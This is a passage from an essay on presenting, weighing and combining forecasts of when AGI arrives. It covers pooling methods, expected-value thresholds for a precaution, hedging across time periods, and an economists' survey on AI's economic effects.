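No experiment seems to have compared these formats for AI timelines, so the evidence comes from other subjects. In the studies of sports forecasts and unemployment figures, a numerical range did little harm to trust and made people slightly more inclined to follow advice. Those studies didn't test whether people can use a range that covers decades. Motivated readers can probably handle three numbers. American universities publish the 25th and 75th percentile test scores of the students they admit, and teenagers use them to plan their applications.

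For a spoken answer, two dates are a good compromise. Adamczewski's wording for the AI Impacts survey gives one year by which the event is unlikely to have happened and another by which it probably will have. Halstead's 10% and 80% dates would suit a minister better than the pair in the table, because they cover the possibility that the event happens surprisingly early.

The type of chart can affect which date readers take from a forecast. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan published an experiment in which non-technical people read forecasts from nine kinds of display. When asked for a best estimate from a probability density curve, people tended to choose the peak unless the chart marked the mean. A reader who did this with Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve would pick 2028, although Kokotajlo thought TED-AI would probably arrive later. A cumulative curve is safer because it has no peak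 for readers to pick, and the forecaster can mark the median on it.

Words are the least reliable format. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates, recalled a 1951 document that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. A fixed scale like the IPCC's defines each term, but readers can still misinterpret it. David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale on people in 24 countries, who took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the misunderstanding, so a forecaster who uses words should put the numbers next to them.

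An editor may cut any of these formats down to one year, so a forecaster can put the probability and the year in the same short phrase. "Even odds by 2029" is harder to trim than "2029, though with considerable uncertainty", and it fits in a headline.

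## Weighing the forecasts and making a decision

Two forecasters can answer all of those questions carefully and still disagree, and someone may have to act before anyone knows who is right. Suppose a government agency is considering a precaution that would halve the damage AGI would do if it arrived by the end of 2030. Without the precaution, that damage would cost $20 billion. Forecaster A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, and forecaster B gives it 12%.

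If the precaution costs $1 billion, it saves $10 billion when AGI arrives in time and nothing when it doesn't. It therefore pays on average whenever the chance of arrival is above 10%. Both forecasters are above that, so the agency can buy the precaution without deciding who is right. The general rule is to buy when

p > c / (r × L)

where p is the chance of the event, c is the price, L is the loss, and r is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents.

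| Price | Threshold | A alone (50%) | B alone (12%) | Average of A and B (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $2.5 billion | 25% | Buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| $4 billion | 40% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

At a price of $2.5 billion, the forecasters' disagreement affects the decision, so the agency needs one probability. The equal-weight average of 31% favours buying the precaution. The average stays above the 25% needed to justify buying as long as A gets a little over a third of the weight. The difference in expected losses is also smaller than the disagreement suggests. At 31%, the agency expects to lose $6.2 billion without the precaution and $5.6 billion with it, including the price.

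With real forecasts, the agency would have four things to do:

1. Match each forecast's definition to the decision.
2. Discount for shared sources and for the forecasters' interests.
3. Combine the probabilities, not the dates.
4. Ask which part of the distribution the decision turns on.

The last step is worth trying first. At $1 billion, it would have made the second and third unnecessary.

### Making the forecasts comparable

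LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, while the Metaculus definition includes building a model car. An agency worried about cyberattacks by AI might face them years before AI meets either definition.

If nobody has forecast the right event, the agency can multiply an AGI forecast by the chance that the damage follows. The example assumed it always does. If it follows only half the time, the precaution saves an average of $5 billion when AGI arrives, and the probability of AGI needed to justify spending $1 billion rises from 10% to 20%. B's 12% is then too low, so the disagreement affects the decision even for the cheap precaution.

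A forecast that depends on a condition needs a similar adjustment. Suppose A's 50% assumes that nobody slows AI down, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts do. If the agency thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past 2030, it would lower A's forecast to 40%.

Shared sources can also distort the average. Suppose two of A's colleagues, who use the same model, also say 50%. Averaging all four people gives about 41%, while counting the three colleagues as one forecaster gives 31%. The best figure is probably in between, because colleagues usually each know some things the others don't. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model forecasters as having partly overlapping information. They argue that differences in what people know often matter more than random error in their judgements. An agency without a statistician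 can ask each forecaster which models, reports and benchmarks they relied on, and group those whose lists are similar.

There is no agreed way to correct for a forecaster's interests. Company leaders' short-term predictions have mostly been somewhat early, but adding a fixed number of years to all their dates would assume that their long-term forecasts err by the same amount. It is safer to work out the decision with and without the forecaster who has a stake. If A were raising money for an AI company, the agency would still buy the $1 billion precaution based on B's 12% alone. If the precaution cost $2.5 billion, the decision would depend on how much A's interest had affected A's forecast, and the agency would do better to find a third forecaster than to guess.

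### Averaging probabilities

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. For forecasts of when something will happen, it averages the cumulative probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w × F_A(t) + (1 − w) × F_B(t)

Here w is the weight on A, between 0 and 1. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same formula to weather, where forecasters can estimate w from past forecasts and their outcomes. AGI forecasters have no comparable record over long horizons, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

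A linear pool, which averages the sources' probabilities, makes most sense when one source is right and nobody can tell which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes several experts, only one of whom has taken all the evidence into account. If the reader has no idea which expert that is, the average of their probabilities is the correct belief.

The linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, misleads when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both started at 50%, each found independent evidence against an event, and both now say 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against, so the combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, and the right answer is 10%. If both had instead started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The linear pool gives 25% in both cases because it doesn't take the experts' starting probabilities into account.

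The pool also tends to spread its probability too widely. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses a proof that pooling two different well-calibrated forecasts gives one that is too wide to be well calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that the extra width can help when the individual forecasters are overconfident. AI forecasters may well be overconfident, since progress in mathematics recently surprised several groups, so the extra width is probably an advantage here.

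Averages are least reliable for very unlikely events. Someone who thinks an event has a 2% chance can overstate that by a lot but can understate it by only two percentage points, so careless answers push the average towards 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives this as one reason why averages become more accurate when moved towards 0% or 100%. It may also be one reason why, in the AI Impacts survey, the average chance AI researchers gave to FAOL within 20 years was much higher than the median.

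### Averaging odds

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so A's 50% is odds of 1 and B's 12% is odds of 0.136. The square root of their product is 0.369, which converts to a probability of 27%. The linear pool gave 31%, so the choice of rule would change the agency's decision only if its threshold fell between 27% and 31%.

The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show where this approach does better, using a coin that may be biased. One person tosses it 100 times and gets 70 heads, and another tosses it 100 times and gets 30. Someone who saw all 200 tosses would think the coin roughly fair. A linear pool of the two people's beliefs has one peak near 70% heads and another near 30%, with little probability in between. Geometric pooling gives a single peak at 50%, though it treats the evidence as 100 tosses instead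 of 200.

Whether AI timelines resemble the coin depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each had a separate, noisy measurement of the same thing, the truth would probably lie between their dates. But people with early and late dates mostly look at the same benchmarks and disagree about what else AGI needs, such as new ideas or data that takes years to collect. If one side is right, AGI could well arrive near its date, so a forecast with two peaks describes the situation better than a date in the middle.

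*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) gives similar general advice. Linear pooling suits forecasters whose information is redundant, while logarithmic pooling suits independent sources. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling is the geometric mean of the odds.

Geometric pooling can fail badly because it gives extreme answers enormous influence. If one forecaster says 50% and a sceptic says one in a million, the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.1%, while the linear pool gives 25%. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the result is zero, whatever everyone else believes. That may be right if the sceptic knows something decisive, but someone filling in a survey may type 0 to mean "very unlikely".

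The other failure is that the probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide the future into the years before 2030, the 2030s, and everything later, including never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, although the three periods cover every possibility. Scaling the total up to 100% gives each period a third, but then the probability for a period depends on which other periods the experts were forecasting. *Average probabilities, not log odds* rejects the method largely for this reason.

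Neither kind of average adds up independent evidence. If two experts both say 25%, both averages are 25%. A reader could combine the evidence by adding the logarithms of the experts' odds, but *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that a simple sum also counts the experts' starting belief twice. The paper multiplies the sum by a weight, which the reader can lower to correct for this double counting and for shared evidence. With two experts, a weight of one half gives the geometric mean of the odds. A weight of 1 gives 10% when both experts say 25%, which is correct only if they started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence.

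For AI timelines, the linear pool is the better default because the forecasts share so much evidence and one extreme forecast can't dominate the result. Calculating the geometric mean of the odds as well takes a minute, and if both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision.

### Why averaging the dates goes wrong

Someone with two median dates might average them. Suppose A and B both have lognormal forecasts with σ = 1, and the end of 2030 is four years away. A's median is then 4 years away and B's is about 13, so the average is 8.5 years, or mid-2035. Averaging the other pairs of dates in the same way, such as the two 10% dates, produces a complete forecast with that median.

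| Method | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Decision at $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 31% | Buy |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 27% | Buy |
| Average the dates | 23% | Don't buy |

The averaged dates understate the early risk because B's dates are much further away. A's 10% date is about one year away and B's is about 3.6 years away, so their average is more than twice as far away as A's. The late dates can't be averaged if B thinks AGI might never happen.

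Averaging dates can still make sense for other purposes. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), it gives a sharper forecast than a linear pool and keeps the shape of the individual forecasts when they share one. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did something similar with forecasts of economic growth and employment in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. For their main results, they took the median of everyone's 10% figures, the median of everyone's 50% figures, and so on, because they thought this would cancel noise and be more accurate. They used a linear pool to show how much people disagreed.

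That is a fair reason to prefer the first method if the goal is an accurate central forecast. But the agency needs the chance of an event by a deadline, and one of its forecasters may be right about how AI works while the other is wrong. It should look up each forecaster's probability that the event happens by the end of 2030 and average those.

### Planning on broad timelines

A pool of A and B is broader than either forecast alone, and Ord thinks everyone's timeline should be broad. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident that their camp is right. He also notes that people known for early or late dates often have wide distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different medians for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a lot. Ord thinks mixing the three, which amounts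 to a linear pool, is a reasonable option for readers.

For his practical argument, he splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into four periods: the current US presidential term, the next one, the one after that, and everything later. The next term is the most likely, at 35%, but a government that planned only for it would have nothing ready if TED-AI came before 2029, and would neglect projects that could use the extra time if TED-AI came late.

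Ord thinks officials often make two mistakes with uncertain timelines. One is to choose whichever plausible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because experts also think it plausible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until AI is already having large effects, and by then only blunt, hurried measures will be left.

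He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. As a starting point, suppose that doubling the spending on preparations for any one period always adds the same benefit, and that all four periods matter equally. The best budget then funds each period in proportion to its probability. If early preparation is worth three times as much, its share should be larger.

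| Arrival of TED-AI | Probability | Best share of the budget, all periods equal | Best share, current term counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 28% | 54% |
| Next term | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| The term after | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | 15% |

Even with the extra weight, nearly half the money goes to later arrival. The model shows why a hedge should change how much of a plan goes to each period without dropping any period. The probabilities have changed since Kokotajlo gave them, and using his team's November forecast would put more money into the current term.

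Ord also defends slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it will still be best about half the time after they allow for AI. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which gave even odds of TED-AI within about five years, the book would keep only about half its value, but it would still be the right choice for someone whose best quick project was less than half as good.

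### When one person can't hedge

A government can spread its money over several periods, but a person choosing a job can't spend 28% of a career on each. In his interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says individuals should specialise while governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each period. Those who can achieve something now should do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI might come first.

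This works only if somebody tracks how the work is spread across periods. If everyone does the same calculation with the same numbers, they will all choose the same period and nobody will work on the others. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the full range of work. Foundations can do more about this than individuals, since they see many applications and can fund the period that applicants have neglected.

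Some public decisions are also all or nothing. A legislature can't partly pass a law to match a 28% chance, but it can pass one now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated ability. This postpones the law's burdens until the event is close.

Ord also distinguishes making a bad decision from feeling bad afterwards. People avoid long projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work pointless in its fourth year. But that regret wouldn't show that starting the project was a mistake, given what they knew at the time.

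### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Many people who work on AI risk give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, usually because less will have been done by then, so one more researcher or official would make a larger difference. Work aimed at early arrival is also easier to plan, because the leading companies, the main techniques and the people in government are already known. Supporters of this approach add that such work often remains useful if AI comes late, whereas plans for a distant future may depend on guesses that turn out wrong.

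Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests this argument by comparing full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Presented as a rough research note, it accepts that early arrival is riskier and more neglected, but it also counts what people gain from extra time. It estimates that the community working on these problems has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, the community's resources would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

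The note also estimates how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI, because preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it protects is better. The estimate is 30% to 50% higher for arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a fast, early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These figures depend on the writers' guesses about politics decades from now, so they are much less certain than their precision suggests.

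The recommendations vary with the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do the most good by preparing for early arrival. Funders should focus on somewhat later arrival, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the long-term future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, should give the most weight to arrival more than ten years away. Tripling the weight on early arrival may therefore suit a researcher much better than a foundation.

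### Whether more timeline work would help

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that the risk has for years been high enough to justify action, and that a good policy should work whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2038. They have also seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker, worse ones because somebody's median forecast changed slightly. They also think that publishing forecast dates encourages audiences to argue about the dates instead of the danger.

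The agency's decision shows when this objection is right. Suppose the agency thinks A and B are equally likely to have the right probability, and a study could settle which does. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the study is worth nothing, because the agency will buy the precaution whatever the study finds. If it costs $2.5 billion, the agency would buy it only if the study showed that A was right. The study would cut the agency's average loss from $5.6 billion to $4.95 billion, so it would be worth up to $650 million. A real study would be worth less, because it could not settle the question completely.

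Defenders of timeline work reply that some choices depend on whether advanced AI arrives a few years sooner or later. A campaigner needs to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI. A foundation has to decide how quickly to spend its money, and a safety researcher has to guess whether the most dangerous AI will resemble today's models.

Someone considering a two-year degree faces the same problem. Suppose the degree would make them 40% more effective in every later year, and their work stops mattering once AI arrives. The degree is worth taking if AI arrives more than seven years after it starts, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years of work without the degree. For a course starting in January 2027, that means AI arriving after the end of 2033.

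Kokotajlo's full distribution can favor taking the degree, even though his early-2026 median of December 2030 favors skipping it. One way to estimate the effect is to assume that AI arrives in the middle of each presidential term, or of the two years left in the current one, and that "later" means 20 years after the course starts. The student then gains the equivalent of 0.6 years of work on average, because the gains from the 24% chance of a late arrival outweigh the losses from an early one. If the degree stops helping ten years after the course starts, however, the student loses about 0.4 years on average. The decision depends on the late end of the distribution and on how long a degree stays useful, so news that moved the median by six months should have little effect on it.

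Each side is therefore right about some decisions. Before asking for a better forecast, someone making a decision can work out which dates would change it. If no plausible date would, they already know enough to decide.

### Separating "when" from "what then"

The agency's example also needed an estimate of how likely the damage is if AGI arrives, which most timelines leave out. Karger and colleagues asked for the two estimates separately in a survey that took about eight hours on average. They ran it between October 2025 and February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

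Participants first gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave it a 14% chance, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Participants then forecast the US economy on the assumption that each scenario came true, and also overall. The economists' median forecasts were:

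| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Readers can put their own timelines into forecasts like these. The economists' median growth forecast under moderate progress was 2.6%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and divides the rest between the other scenarios in the same proportions as the economists, gets growth of about 2.8%. This reader disagrees strongly with the economists about AI, but their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

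The difference is larger for extreme outcomes. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecast for 2050 gave about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work. This adds about two percentage points to the overall risk of that outcome if rapid progress has a 14% chance of happening, and about seven if it has a 50% chance. An official deciding whether to build an emergency system of income support should care about such extreme outcomes, so the timeline matters a great deal to that decision.

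The survey by Karger and colleagues suggested that different expectations about the rate of AI progress explain little of the economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects. The researcher Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they were the main reason people disagree. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the total variance, a measure of spread. Disagreement between economists about the effects within a scenario accounted for 16%, and individual economists' own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 79%.

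This is good evidence that settling the date would leave most of the economic questions open. It is weaker evidence about people with very early timelines, because few of them took part. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, and the researchers accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views about AI. The scenarios also combined progress in robotics with progress in office work, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines, and the analysis would count some of that difference as disagreement about the economy. The researchers think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

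The survey's graphs of past growth and employment may also have kept forecasts close to historical levels. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed as a possibility.

Uncertainty about AI's effects can make even a sensible precaution unreliable. Retraining for displaced workers was the economists' favourite of six policies, with 72% in favour. But several warned that if progress were rapid, AI might advance faster than people could retrain. An official who relied on the economists' support for retraining could therefore choose a policy that fails in the scenario where workers need help most.

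### Governments and AI timelines

Officials hear AI timelines. Kokotajlo gave his to a Senate subcommittee, and staff at the Congressional Budget Office attended a seminar on the Chicago paper. Government decisions that depended on a timeline are much harder to find. In February 2026, the budget office projected that about 62% of adults will be working or looking for work in the late 2040s, almost the same as today. If the office used an AI timeline to make that projection, the timeline had little effect.

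Ord gives the clearest example, though he mentions it only in passing and doesn't name an official or a document as a source. He says the White House considered how its controls on exporting advanced chips to China might backfire, and that it had shorter timelines in mind while drafting them. Blocking China's access to chips slows its AI companies now, but it also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. The controls therefore look better if powerful AI arrives before that industry catches up than if it arrives afterwards.

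In a simplified version of that decision, suppose China's chip industry would catch up by January 2033, and the controls would do as much good if AI arrives before then as harm if it arrives later. They are then worth having if the chance of arrival before 2033 is above 50%. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put that chance at 63%. Ord's figure is somewhere between 20% and 50%, since he gives a 20% chance within five years and his median is 2038, though he was forecasting a somewhat different event. The average of the two forecasts is therefore between about 42% and 57%, which doesn't settle the question. A better forecast would be worth paying for here, as would a better estimate of how quickly China can build a chip industry.
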